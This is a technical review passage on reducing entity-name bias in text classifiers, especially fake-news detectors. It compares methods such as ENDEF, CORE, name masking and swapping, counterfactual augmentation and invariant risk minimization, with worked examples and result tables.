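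Comparing BERT and RoBERTa on the same edited texts gives some evidence that the edits did not often change the correct label. When the edits removed "no" from hypotheses whose premise contained a word like "there" or "is", BERT's probability of contradiction fell by about 7 points and RoBERTa's hardly moved. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so it should also have responded if the correct label had often changed. This argument does not cover the six cues that affected both models. For those, researchers could make a second edit of similar size that leaves the cue in place. If removing the cue lowered the probability by 8 points and the second edit lowered it by 5, only about 3 points would be due to the cue.

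Replacing a name usually requires a smaller edit than removing a negation, and it rarely changes the correct label. But a story about a Senate vote becomes strange if a mayor's name replaces a senator's, and a classifier may respond to the mismatch instead of the name. Averaging over many replacement names that fit the same role would help separate these effects, since one mismatched name would have little influence on the result.

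## Modelling the effect of the names separately and removing it

If part of a detector's output comes from the names in a story, developers can try to estimate that part and leave it out. Zhu and colleagues' method for this, ENDEF (entity debiasing framework), trains a second network on the names alone so that the main network learns less from them.

### How ENDEF works

A tagging tool first lists the entities in each story. The entity network receives only this list and produces a logit r_E for "fake". The text network, which can be almost any existing detector, receives the whole story, names included, and produces a logit r_P. Training adjusts the two together so that their combined prediction fits the labels:

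ŷ = σ(α·r_P + (1 − α)·r_E)

Zhu and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and settled on 0.8. The full loss has a second term, with a weight of 0.2:

L = ℓ(ŷ, y) + 0.2 · ℓ(σ(r_E), y)

The extra term trains the entity network to predict the label by itself. Without this term, the entity network might learn very little, because the text network also receives the names.

After training, developers drop the entity network and use σ(r_P) as the prediction. Suppose a story has r_P = 0.5 and r_E = −3. The combined logit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, which gives a 45% chance that the story is fake, so it would count as real. The text network alone gives σ(0.5), or 62%, so the story counts as fake.

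Zhu and colleagues justify this step with their causal graph. They treat ŷ as the total effect of the entities and r_E as the natural direct effect, the influence along E → Y. Dropping r_E is supposed to leave only the influence that passes through the text.

### How much the text network still learns from names

The gradient of the combined loss with respect to r_P is α(ŷ − y), which sets how strongly each story changes the text network. If 95% of the stories with a given name are real, r_E is about −3. Before the text network has learned anything (r_P = 0), the combined prediction is then a 35% chance that a story with this name is fake. The gradient is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 if the story is real, compared with 0.40 if r_E were zero, and its size is 0.52 if the story is fake. The text network therefore learns less from stories whose label the name already predicts and more from those whose label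 contradicts that prediction.

This slows the learning of the name but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the name were the only evidence, training would stop changing the text network once ŷ reached 5%, the true share of fakes. With r_E at −3, that happens when r_P is also −3, because the two weights add up to one. The text network would then rely on the name as much as an ordinary detector does.

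Other evidence in the story improves matters somewhat. Let s be the logit of the best possible prediction from the whole story. At the lowest possible loss, the combined logit equals s, and the extra term holds r_E at the logit that the names alone support. It follows that

r_P = (s − 0.2·r_E) / 0.8

Dividing by 0.8 never changes the predicted label, so at this point ENDEF amounts to an ordinary detector with a fifth of the names-only logit subtracted. In the earlier story about the senator, the wording contributed 1.5 and the name −2.2, giving a logit of −0.7. ENDEF's text network would give −0.33, or a 42% chance that the story is fake, so the label would still be "real". Removing the name's whole contribution would raise that chance to 82%.

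In practice, training stops well before it reaches this ideal. Zhu and colleagues used validation results to decide when to end each run, so their text networks may rely on names less than the formula implies.

### The older idea of a bias-only ensemble

ENDEF resembles the bias-only ensemble, a method researchers had already used for other shortcuts. They train one model on only the suspected cue, combine its output with the main model's during training, and afterwards use the main model alone. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) compares several ways of combining the two. It deals with biases tied to features that a model can't ignore because they are essential to the task, as names in news stories often are.

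A common choice is the product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one. With two labels, this is the same as adding the logits:

ŷ = σ(r_P + r_E)

If r_E is again the logit that the names alone support, the loss is now lowest when r_P = s − r_E. The main model's logit therefore excludes all of the names-only logit. For the senator's story, it is −0.7 − (−2.2) = 1.5, which corresponds to the 82% above. ENDEF is a milder version of this method, in which the entity network has a quarter of the text network's weight.

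A milder correction can be better, because a name and the wording around it often carry the same information. Suppose that hoaxes about one footballer tend to contain the phrase "sources close to the club", and that in the training data his name and this phrase never appear without each other. The name alone supports a logit of 2, and so do the name and phrase together. The product of experts leaves 2 − 2 = 0, so the main model learns nothing from the phrase, though it might have helped to catch a hoax about another player. Under ENDEF's weights the text network keeps a logit of 2, but training doesn't determine how much of it comes from the phrase and how much from the name.

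### Results on later news

Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on Weibo items from 2010–2017 and tested them on 3,711 items from 2018. They did the same with GossipCop, a set of English-language entertainment news, using stories from 2000–2017 for training and 2,359 from 2018 for testing. They added ENDEF to five detectors:

- BiGRU, a network that processes the words in order, in both directions
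- EANN, which they trained so that its features would not reveal the year of publication
- BERT
- MDFEND, which combines several sub-networks and weights them by year
- BERT-Emo, which adds measures of emotion to BERT

The table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Detector | Weibo | Weibo with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.7 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
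| EANN | 71.6 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| BERT | 76.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MDFEND | 70.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| BERT-Emo | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

The gains are 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and 0.1 to 1.1 on GossipCop, and all except EANN's on GossipCop are statistically significant. But the gains are small compared with the differences between detectors. On Weibo, BERT without ENDEF scores higher than BiGRU, EANN and MDFEND with it.

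On Weibo, BERT-Emo's average predicted chance that a fake item was fake rose from 49% to 58%. A general shift towards predicting "fake" would also raise this average, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the chance that a random fake item scores higher than a random real one also rose, from 87.4% to 88.4%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on GossipCop to the length of its items, which average 606 words or tokens against 120 for Weibo and so contain more evidence besides the names. However, the detectors received at most 170 tokens of any item, so they never processed most of a typical GossipCop story. Perhaps the links between names and labels changed less in entertainment news, but the paper has no table of GossipCop entities to show this.

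Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. First, the validation items used to decide when to stop training came from 2018, like the test items, and a developer in 2017 would not have had them. The detectors without ENDEF had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Second, only ENDEF has the extra setting α, and Zhu and colleagues do not specify which data they used to choose it.

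Training also included data augmentation. For each story, the program chose at random between two policies, one that deleted or masked each word with a probability of 10% and one that did so only to entities. Hiding some of the names during training can make a detector less dependent on them even without an entity network. The paper reports no experiment that separates the effect of the augmentation from that of the entity network. Because the correction is mild at α = 0.8, the augmentation could account for a good part of the gain.

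The online test used 30,977 real items and 774 fake ones, collected over ten months of 2021 from a Chinese detection system that the researchers run. Business rules kept them from publishing absolute scores, so they report relative changes. With ENDEF, macro F1 rose by 0.6% to 2.6% and F1 on the fake items by 1.1% to 6.5%. EANN's accuracy fell by 0.8%, but accuracy means little here because labelling every item real would be 97.6% accurate. BERT-Emo with ENDEF did best, and by 2022 it was handling thousands of suspicious items a day.

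### Subtracting a prediction after training

Developers can also leave training unchanged and correct the output afterwards. *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does this, drawing on earlier work in computer vision. *Accurate Use of Label Dependency in Multi-Label Text Classification* (2023) describes one such earlier method for answering questions about images, which subtracts the direct effect of the question's language from the total effect.

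Their method, CORSAIR, runs an ordinary trained classifier f three times. It receives the document x, then a version x̃ in which the main content words are masked and the context words remain, and finally an input x̂ with no information about the document. The corrected output is

c(x) = f(x) − λ̂·f(x̂) − λ̃·f(x̃)

The output for x̂ measures the classifier's general preference for certain labels, and the output for x̃ is meant to measure the influence of words that should not matter. A summarisation tool classes about 62% of the words as content. The researchers then search for the two weights, between −2 and 2, that give the best score on the validation set.

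Qian and colleagues tested CORSAIR on eleven datasets, from political news to shopping queries. It raised the average macro F1 of TextCNN, a small convolutional network, from 30.1% to 35.3%, but RoBERTa's only from 68.6% to 69.8%. More than half of RoBERTa's gain came from one dataset of texts about the economy, where its score rose by 7.8 points. RoBERTa did slightly worse on two of the smallest datasets. The researchers used ordinary test sets and did not build any in which the usual link between a word and a label fails.

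The subtraction can also make results worse. For a classifier that already used balanced and augmented data, the average was 45.3% without CORSAIR and 46.7% with it, but it fell to 40.8% when the researchers left out the label-preference term and subtracted only f(x̃). This is possibly because f(x̃) also includes the general label preference, so subtracting it alone removes more than the influence of the context words. The label-preference term can compensate because its weight may be negative.

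Qian and colleagues also tried training a classifier directly on the corrected output c(x), but this gave no improvement over standard training. Whichever output the loss applies to will learn to fit the training labels, including by using shortcuts, so the correction works only if developers train one output and predict with another. ENDEF does this by training the combined logit and predicting with r_P.

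### CORE

CORSAIR does not aim at names in particular, and its summarisation tool could class a name as content or as context. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to names in CORE, their method for relation extraction. The model runs on the full sentence, on the two entity names with every other word masked, and on an input with the names masked too. CORE then computes, for every relation,

Y_final = Y_x − λ₁·Y_(x̄,e) − λ₂·Y_x̄

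where Y_x is the output for the full sentence, Y_(x̄,e) the output for the names alone, and Y_x̄ the output for the blank input. The weights again come from a search between −2 and 2 on the validation set. When a dataset gives the entities' types, CORE also rules out relations that don't fit them, such as a "date of birth" between two companies.

In one test sentence, farmhands demand that a woman named Bibi convert to Islam. A RoBERTa-based model called IRE labelled the relation between "Bibi" and "Islam" as "religion", and it gave the same answer from the names alone. Suppose its logits for "religion" and "no relation" were 4 and 3 with the full sentence, and 3 and 1 with only the names. With λ₁ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 0, the corrected logits are 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 and 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and the answer becomes "no relation". The correction also changed the real model's answer to "no relation", which is correct.

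IRE gave the same answer from the names alone for more than half of the examples it had labelled as a job title, an employer or a person's origin.

Wang and colleagues applied CORE to both IRE and LUKE on four datasets: TACRED, two relabelled versions of it and SemEval. CORE raised macro F1 by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all eight comparisons, while masking the names lowered it every time. The names-only term accounts for most of LUKE's gain on TACRED, where macro F1 rose from 58.8% to 61.7% with the term but only to 59.5% without it.

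They also built a harder test set of only the examples where the names-only prediction is wrong. The table shows macro F1 (%) on two of the datasets.

| Model | TACRED, all | TACRED, names mislead | Re-TACRED, all | Re-TACRED, names mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 58.8 | 51.9 | 80.2 | 65.3 |
| LUKE with CORE | 61.7 | 69.3 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| IRE | 63.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 | 68.1 |
| IRE with CORE | 64.4 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 |

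CORE's gains of 17 or 18 points come from a test that favours it. The researchers selected examples where the model's top answer from the names alone is wrong, and CORE lowers the score of that answer. A method that subtracted far too much would also do well on this test, just as the guesser beat a reversed benchmark by favouring rare answers.

The corrected models even score higher on examples where the names mislead than on the whole test set. This suggests that they do worse where the names point to the right relation, but it doesn't prove it, because macro F1 on a whole set is not an average of the scores on its parts. Separate scores for the remaining examples would have shown whether they do.

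### Whether the correction is causal

The causal graphs behind these methods differ. Zhu and colleagues draw an arrow from the entities to the text, whereas Wang and colleagues draw it from the text to the entities, because a program finds the names in the sentence. Both arrive at much the same correction, which suggests that it depends little on the graph.

ENDEF's claim that r_E is a direct effect is hard to defend, because the entity network learns P(Y | E), an association that includes every source of correlation between names and labels. In the invented example of the news agency and the gossip site, naming the senator had no effect on whether a story was true, yet an entity network would still learn a logit of −2.2 for him. Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, argue that an unobserved confounder of texts and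 labels creates spurious correlations in training data, but ENDEF's graph has no such variable.

The text network also still receives the names after r_E is dropped. Swapping the names could show whether the network has stopped using them, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test. They show two fake stories that the corrected detector labels with more confidence, but neither is much evidence about names in general.

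CORE is more justified in calling itself causal, at least about the model, because masking the text and running the model again is a real intervention on its input and shows how that model responds to names. But the subtraction assumes that names add the same amount to the logits with or without a sentence around them. Suppose a different sentence does state a woman's religion and produces the same logits as the one about Bibi. "Religion" leads by 1 with the full sentence and by 2 with the names alone. If the names contribute only 0.5 of the lead within the sentence, the wording contributes the other 0.5, but CORE subtracts 1.2 and changes a correct answer. A single λ₁ for the whole dataset can be right on average and still make errors like this one. The names-only input, a row of masks with two names in it, is also unlike anything in the labelled training data.

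I think the best case for these methods is a practical one.

A developer who wants a detector to keep working when the news changes doesn't need to know why a name was associated with a label, because any of the possible reasons can stop holding. For this purpose, it helps that the entity network learns the whole association, including any part due to confounding.

Partial removal also makes sense because not every link between a name and a label reverses over time. Weibo items naming Beijing were fake more often than average both before 2018 and in 2018, so a detector that ignored the name completely would have lost some useful evidence. ENDEF also improved five quite different detectors on news from a later year, including EANN, whose training already discourages features tied to particular years. CORE needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a relation extraction model already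 in use, although the model then has to be run extra times.

### Later work

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), a team that includes four of ENDEF's six authors, turned from names to topics in *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*. News on a given topic can follow a recognisable pattern over time, so their method forecasts how the mix of news will change and uses the forecast to guide training towards examples that resemble the coming period. They report better results than existing methods on data split by date. Forecasting addresses changes in how common each topic is, which ENDEF does not, because it removes only the influence of names.

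ENDEF has become a standard baseline. *LLM-GAN* (2024) includes it among six trained baselines but describes another of them, ARG, as the state of the art. ARG is a 2024 detector that uses rationales to guide its predictions. *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), which models the intent behind a news story, also uses ENDEF as a baseline. These comparisons rank whole detectors, and a newer detector may win because it represents the text better. To measure what the entity network adds, researchers would have to run the same detector with and without that network, using the same data augmentation both times.

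FaKnow, an open-source library of fake-news detectors, includes a version of ENDEF that gives the entity network a default weight of 0.1, where the original used 0.2. By the formula for r_P, anyone who keeps that default tests a correction about half as strong.

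## Masking, replacing and rewriting names in the text

ENDEF and CORE leave the names in the text and correct the classifier's output. The alternative is to change the text itself so that names carry less information about the label. ENDEF also does a little of this by hiding names at random in some stories during training.

A fake post from 2020 can illustrate how the methods differ. It claims that 18 countries, including the US, the UK and Australia, want India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to lead a task force against the coronavirus.

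### Deleting the name or describing its bearer

Murayama and colleagues took this post from their Covid-19 dataset and masked it in five ways. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names and tags their type, first marked the people and places. The two simplest methods delete each name or replace it with its type, such as PER for a person or LOC for a location. The other three replace a person's name with a position from Wikidata, an online database, or with an occupation if Wikidata lists no position. "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 should both become "President of the United States".

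The table shows part of the post under each method and BERT's accuracy in per cent. "Same" is the average over four datasets when BERT is trained and tested on the same dataset, and "other" is the average over the twelve combinations of training on one dataset and testing on another. "Later" is the accuracy on fact-checked headlines from 2016–2018 after training on those from 2012–2015.

| Method | Part of the post | Same | Other | Later |
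|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | US UK and Australia request PM Modi to head a task force | 78.7 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
| Delete names | and request PM to head a task force | 76.8 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Types | LOC LOC and LOC request PM PER to head a task force | 77.4 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Wikidata for people | US UK and Australia request PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] to head a task force | 77.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
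| Wikidata, other names deleted | and request PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] to head a task force | 75.6 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Wikidata, types for other names | LOC LOC and LOC request PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] to head a task force | 74.7 | 57.5 | 64.4 |

Plain deletion has the highest average accuracy on other datasets, although Murayama and colleagues emphasize the Wikidata methods more. Most of the gain comes from tests on the Covid posts. After training on the older headlines, accuracy on those posts rose from 53.0% to 66.4% with deletion and 68.9% with Wikidata positions. In the nine comparisons that don't use the Covid posts for testing, the combination of Wikidata positions and types lost about a point, and every other method gained only about a point. Two of the test sets are also small, with 51 and 100 articles. The later headlines are better evidence because they come from the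 same source as the training data and there are 2,389 of them. Only the first two Wikidata methods did significantly better than no masking on those headlines.

Wikidata listed Modi as Chief Minister of Gujarat, an office he had left in 2014. It probably gave an outdated position for Boris Johnson too, since the third most common position in the Covid posts was "Mayor of London", a post he had left in 2016. An outdated position is in effect another name for one person and doesn't link him to other holders of his current office. Only 35% of the positions in the Covid posts also occurred in the older headlines, so a classifier trained on those headlines had learned nothing about the rest.

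Replacing a name with the person's position can preserve the bias, even when the position is correct. Obama's name in the older headlines and Trump's in the Covid posts were both associated with fake items. Replacing both names with "President of the United States" lets a classifier apply the same shortcut to the next president, and that shortcut works only as long as hoaxes keep targeting whoever is in office.

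Masking also depends on the recogniser finding the name. In the Covid posts, a link followed by "donaldtrump" occurred only in fake items, and a recogniser could easily miss a name written as one word. The surrounding words can also identify the person. In the older headlines, 80% of the occurrences of "care law" were in fake items, compared with 69% for "barack obama", so deleting his name would leave a stronger cue to the same topic.

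### Swapping in another name

Instead of masking Modi's name, developers can replace it during training with another randomly chosen person's name and keep the label "fake". The new names carry no information about the label because they are chosen independently of it. Replacing the name also keeps the sentence grammatical, which deleting it often doesn't.

Swapping names at random could produce phrases like "PM Taylor Swift". *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method for training entity recognisers that filters out some bad swaps by keeping a new example only if a second model correctly recognises the replacement name. In fake news detection, this filter would miss a more serious problem. If another politician's name replaces the winner's in a true report of an election result, the report becomes false but keeps the label "real". Swapping is safer in sentiment analysis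 and relation extraction, where the rest of the sentence usually determines the label.

### Mixing a name with its neighbours

Masking a name removes everything it conveys, and replacing it at random may turn a prime minister into a singer. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) try to keep what similar entities have in common.

Their causal graph has arrows from the text X and the entities E to the label Y, and an arrow between X and E that may point either way. To remove the influence of a particular entity, they start from the adjustment formula

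P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E)

This averages the prediction over all entities, weighted by how common each one is. In the earlier example, the detector gave the senator's story a 33% chance of being fake, and would have given it 98% with the mayor's name. If the two are equally common, the adjusted prediction is 65%, whichever of them the story names.

The direction of the arrow between the text X and the entities E matters under an intervention, although Wang and colleagues treat the two directions as equivalent because both fit the same observations. If the text determines the entities, intervening on the text changes them too. The correct weight is then P(E | X) instead of P(E), which gives the ordinary, biased prediction. The formula is easier to defend as a design goal, which is to predict as if names were assigned to texts at random.

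Running a model on every possible name would be slow, and many of the resulting texts would make no sense. Wang and colleagues therefore add the model's input layer M to the graph, between the text and entities on one side and the label on the other, and change the name only there. The input layer represents each token by a vector called its embedding. For the token "Modi", with embedding e₀, the method finds the three tokens with the closest embeddings, perhaps the surnames of other politicians, and replaces e₀ with a mixture:

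e′ = w₀e₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃

The weights are at least zero and sum to one, so e′ lies within the convex hull of the four embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all. During training, the method picks a random point in this region each time, and at test time it uses the centre.

The table compares the methods on two tasks. For relation extraction, the model is RoBERTa, the shifted test set is EntRED, a version of TACRED with different names, and the score is F1. For reading comprehension, which means finding the answer to a question in a passage, the model is SpanBERT, a 2019 relative of BERT. The original data come from TriviaQA, the shifted test set replaces the answers with other names, and the score is the percentage of exactly correct answers.

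| Method | TACRED | EntRED | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| CORE | 71.3 | 61.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Mask | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Same-type swap | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Mixture of neighbours | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Masking nearly closes the gap between the TACRED and EntRED scores, but only by lowering the TACRED score by about 10 points. The mixture barely lowers the TACRED score and gives the highest score on EntRED. In reading comprehension, the researchers applied the mixture to training data in which they had already swapped the answers. Swapping alone accounts for 7.7 of the 9.1 points gained on the shifted set, and the mixture adds the other 1.4.

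In relation extraction, marking each entity's type in the input is simpler than mixing and helps about as much. When Wang and colleagues did this without any mixing, RoBERTa scored 74.6 on TACRED and 68.9 on EntRED, slightly better than with mixing alone. Using both raised the scores to 75.3 and 71.8, so the neighbours in the mixture seem to add information that the coarse type labels lack.

The method can't remove a bias that the neighbours share. If the names of several Indian politicians are all associated with fake posts, mixing their embeddings leaves much of that association in place. Taking more neighbours dilutes the original name further but also loses more useful information. On EntRED, the score was highest with a moderate number of neighbours. RoBERTa has no embeddings for whole names, so the method mixes each token separately. The neighbours of a fragment of a rare surname may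 not be names.

### The version for closed models

Developers who can reach a model only through its prompts can't change its embeddings. For them, Wang and colleagues turned the method into four steps:

1. Replace each name in the passage and the question with a placeholder.
2. Ask the model for two entities similar to the original.
3. Define the placeholder by listing all three names in random order.
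4. Put this definition in front of the passage and the question.

For the Modi post, the prompt could begin "Assume that PERSON can be any of Shinzo Abe, Narendra Modi and Boris Johnson". In one published example, Bill Gates visits a Microsoft building, and GPT-3.5 had to decide whether the sentence describes him as the company's founder or as a visitor. It answered "founder" when given the original names and "visitor" when given the placeholders.

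Wang and colleagues tested a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 on passages edited to contradict what the model had probably memorised. Without special task instructions, their method raised the share of exactly correct answers in reading comprehension by 20.5 points over the best competing prompt. In relation extraction, it lowered the memorisation ratio by 17.6 points. This ratio is the share of old answers among cases where the model gives either the old answer or the correct new one.

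The placeholder needs a definition. Without one, the memorisation ratio fell to zero, but F1 in relation extraction also fell from 71.8 to 37.9, because the model no longer had information about the entities. When the original subject and object stood at the same position in their two lists of names, the model could match them up again, and the memorisation ratio rose. The reported gains are probably larger than developers would see on ordinary text, because the reading test included only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, and the relation test included only names placed in a sentence that expresses a different relation.

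### Changing the label and keeping the name

All these methods change the name and keep the label. To create counterfactually augmented data, an editor instead keeps the name and makes the smallest change to the text that gives it a different label. Developers then train on both versions. If 92 of 100 reviews naming Spielberg are positive, then 92 of the edited versions are negative and 8 are positive. The combined data contain his name 100 times with each label, so the name alone no longer predicts the label.

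Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and inference examples so that each text fit a new label, stayed coherent and had no unnecessary changes. A review took about five minutes to edit, and the whole study cost $10,778. The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with ones trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple linear classifier based on word counts. The last three columns show accuracy on texts from other sources.

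| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| SVM, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence of general robustness, because the training data contained the same kind of edits. BERT's gains of 4 to 5 points on the other sources are better evidence, and it lost less than 2 points on the original reviews.

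Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original reviews with the edited passages removed. The remaining words should have fitted either label, but the SVM still classified 57.8% of complete reviews correctly, so those words must have contained clues to the label. BERT did no better than chance in this test.

Wang and Culotta automated the editing in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. Their program finds words that a simple classifier weights heavily, and keeps those for which a review with the opposite label has a different word in a nearly identical context. It then replaces these words with antonyms and reverses the label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review with "interesting" in place of "boring", and "free" now appears with both labels. The classifier's weight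 for "free" moved only from −1.41 to −0.92, which left much of the bias in place.

On full-length film reviews, the automatic edits raised accuracy on human-edited reviews from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered it on the originals from 81.6% to 74.2%. When the same program used a list of 282 words chosen by people, accuracy was 85.7% on the edited reviews and 77.3% on the originals. With edits written by people, it was 86.9% and 81.8%. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) let a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and classifiers trained on these rewrites did better on most shifted test sets than those trained on the crowd workers' edits.

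Swapping a word for its antonym would not make the Modi post true. An editor would have to know what happened, and the easiest correction would be to write that no country had made such a request.

### Why minimal edits can fail

If editors corrected most hoaxes with a denial, a classifier could learn to label denials as real and neglect other evidence. Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose an inference example says that two children are eating, and the editor changes "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, as a spurious name would, so the classifier learns to ignore it and will miss a contradiction that depends on the number of children.

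They demonstrate this with a linear model that has causal features, whose link to the label is stable, and spurious ones, whose link disappears in the test data. If editors change every causal feature, the model gives the spurious features no weight, which is the ideal outcome. Now let a be the share of the causal features' squared strength that the editors change. When the causal and spurious features are equally strong and all have unit variance, the model's average squared deviation from the ideal prediction is

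1/6 with ordinary data, and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits

The edits therefore make the model worse if a is below one half. (Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to one half.)

Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa on inference data fit this explanation. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on other insertions, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. When they included more types of edit without adding examples, accuracy rose on MNLI, a dataset from other sources.

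But even with all the types included, the edits did not reliably help. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction, because the workers often created contradictions by adding a negation. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had likewise found no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data.

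The difference from the film reviews probably comes from the task. A review conveys its sentiment mostly through expressions of opinion, and an editor has to change nearly all of them to reverse the label. In inference, changing one verb, number or negation is often enough, so each edit leaves most of the causal features untouched. Fake news seems closer to inference, because changing one detail can make a true report false.

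### Counterfactual contrastive learning

Later methods also use training to shape how the classifier's internal representations of a text's different versions relate to each other. *PairCFR* (2024) does this with pairs of original and edited texts, so that the classifier relies less exclusively on the edited words.

Cheng and colleagues do without human edits. Their method, CPNS, selects words that an initial classifier relies on and ranks them by a weighted sum of their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. It treats the top-ranked words as causal and the rest as spurious. One of their examples is "The salads at Carl are so disgusting". Hiding the restaurant's name should hardly change the classifier's representation of this sentence, while hiding "disgusting" should change it a lot. If g(s) is the representation of sentence s, the training loss that expresses this is

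L = L_ce + λ [sim(g(s), g(s without causal words)) − sim(g(s), g(s without spurious words))]

where L_ce is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, sim is cosine similarity and λ sets the weight of the new term. (Cheng and colleagues print the two similarities in the opposite order, which would reward the reverse of what their diagram shows.)

Each sentiment classifier was trained on one of three datasets (food reviews, IMDB or SST-2) and tested on the other two. The table shows the average accuracy over the six combinations. TarNet, the strongest competing method on average, selects words by their average effect on the label. ALBERT is a compact version of BERT.

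| Model | Standard training | TarNet | CPNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | 85.1% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| ALBERT | 83.5% | 84.4% | 85.3% |

The gains over standard training are about 2 points, and those over TarNet about 1. For RoBERTa, nearly half of the total gain comes from one combination, SST-2 to food reviews, and a competing method did better in three of the six combinations. CPNS partly addresses Joshi and He's objection because it covers every word the initial classifier relies on, not just those an editor changed. But it can hide only single words, so it can't represent evidence that depends on several words together.

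It is less certain whether CPNS would recognise a misleading name. Its estimates of necessity and sufficiency assume that, once the rest of the sentence is known, nothing else connects the word's presence to the label. If the calculation ignored the rest of the sentence, "Spielberg" in SST-2 would have a probability of sufficiency of about 82%, because 92% of the examples naming him are positive, compared with 56% overall. CPNS must therefore estimate the other words' influence well enough to lower that figure, or it will class his name as causal and train the classifier to rely on it. Cheng and colleagues' cross-dataset tests do not measure whether it does this for names.

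## Penalising features whose link to the label varies

CPNS uses only a single dataset to assess whether "Spielberg" expresses praise or only tends to accompany it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, known as IRM, that uses data from several environments, such as different years. If a name predicts the label well in one year and less well in the next, training can penalise the classifier for relying on it, without anyone having to identify the name first.

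### How the penalty works

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the goal is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The sum rewards accurate predictions, as in standard training. The condition requires the same classifier to be best in every environment. A feature breaks this condition if its link to the label changes, because the best classifier for one year would give it more weight than the best classifier for another.

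This problem has two levels, since checking the condition means searching for the best classifier in each environment, and that makes it hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version in practice. Φ now produces the logit itself, and w is no longer trained but fixed at the number 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The derivative measures how the loss in one environment would change if all the logits were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If it is zero, the logits already have the best overall scale for that environment. λ controls how much weight the derivative gets relative to accuracy.

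Suppose a fake-news detector has two clues, the wording of a story and the politician it names. The wording points to the correct label in 75% of stories every year. The name points to the correct label in 90% of stories in the first year and 80% in the second. Half the stories are fake in both years, and the two clues are independent among stories with the same label. The table compares three rules, each with the logits that standard training would give it on the pooled data. The last column shows what happens if the name later points to the correct label in only 10% of stories.

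| Rule | Loss, both years added | Penalty | Total with λ = 100 | Accuracy in training years | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and name | 0.71 | 0.0067 | 1.37 | 85% | 10% |
| Name only | 0.85 | 0.0150 | 2.35 | 85% | 10% |
| Wording only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 75% | 75% |

The name-only rule has logits of ±1.73, which correspond to its pooled accuracy of 85%. The first year's loss would be lowest if these logits were 1.27 times as large, and the second year's if they were 0.80 times as large. The wording-only rule needs no rescaling in either year, so its penalty is zero. Standard training would choose the first of the three rules, but with λ above about 62, the wording-only rule has the lowest total.

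If the name had instead been right in 85% of stories in both years, all three penalties would be zero, and IRM would choose the same rule as standard training for any λ. Splitting one dataset at random has the same effect, apart from sampling noise. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data from different sources destroys the information about which links are stable.

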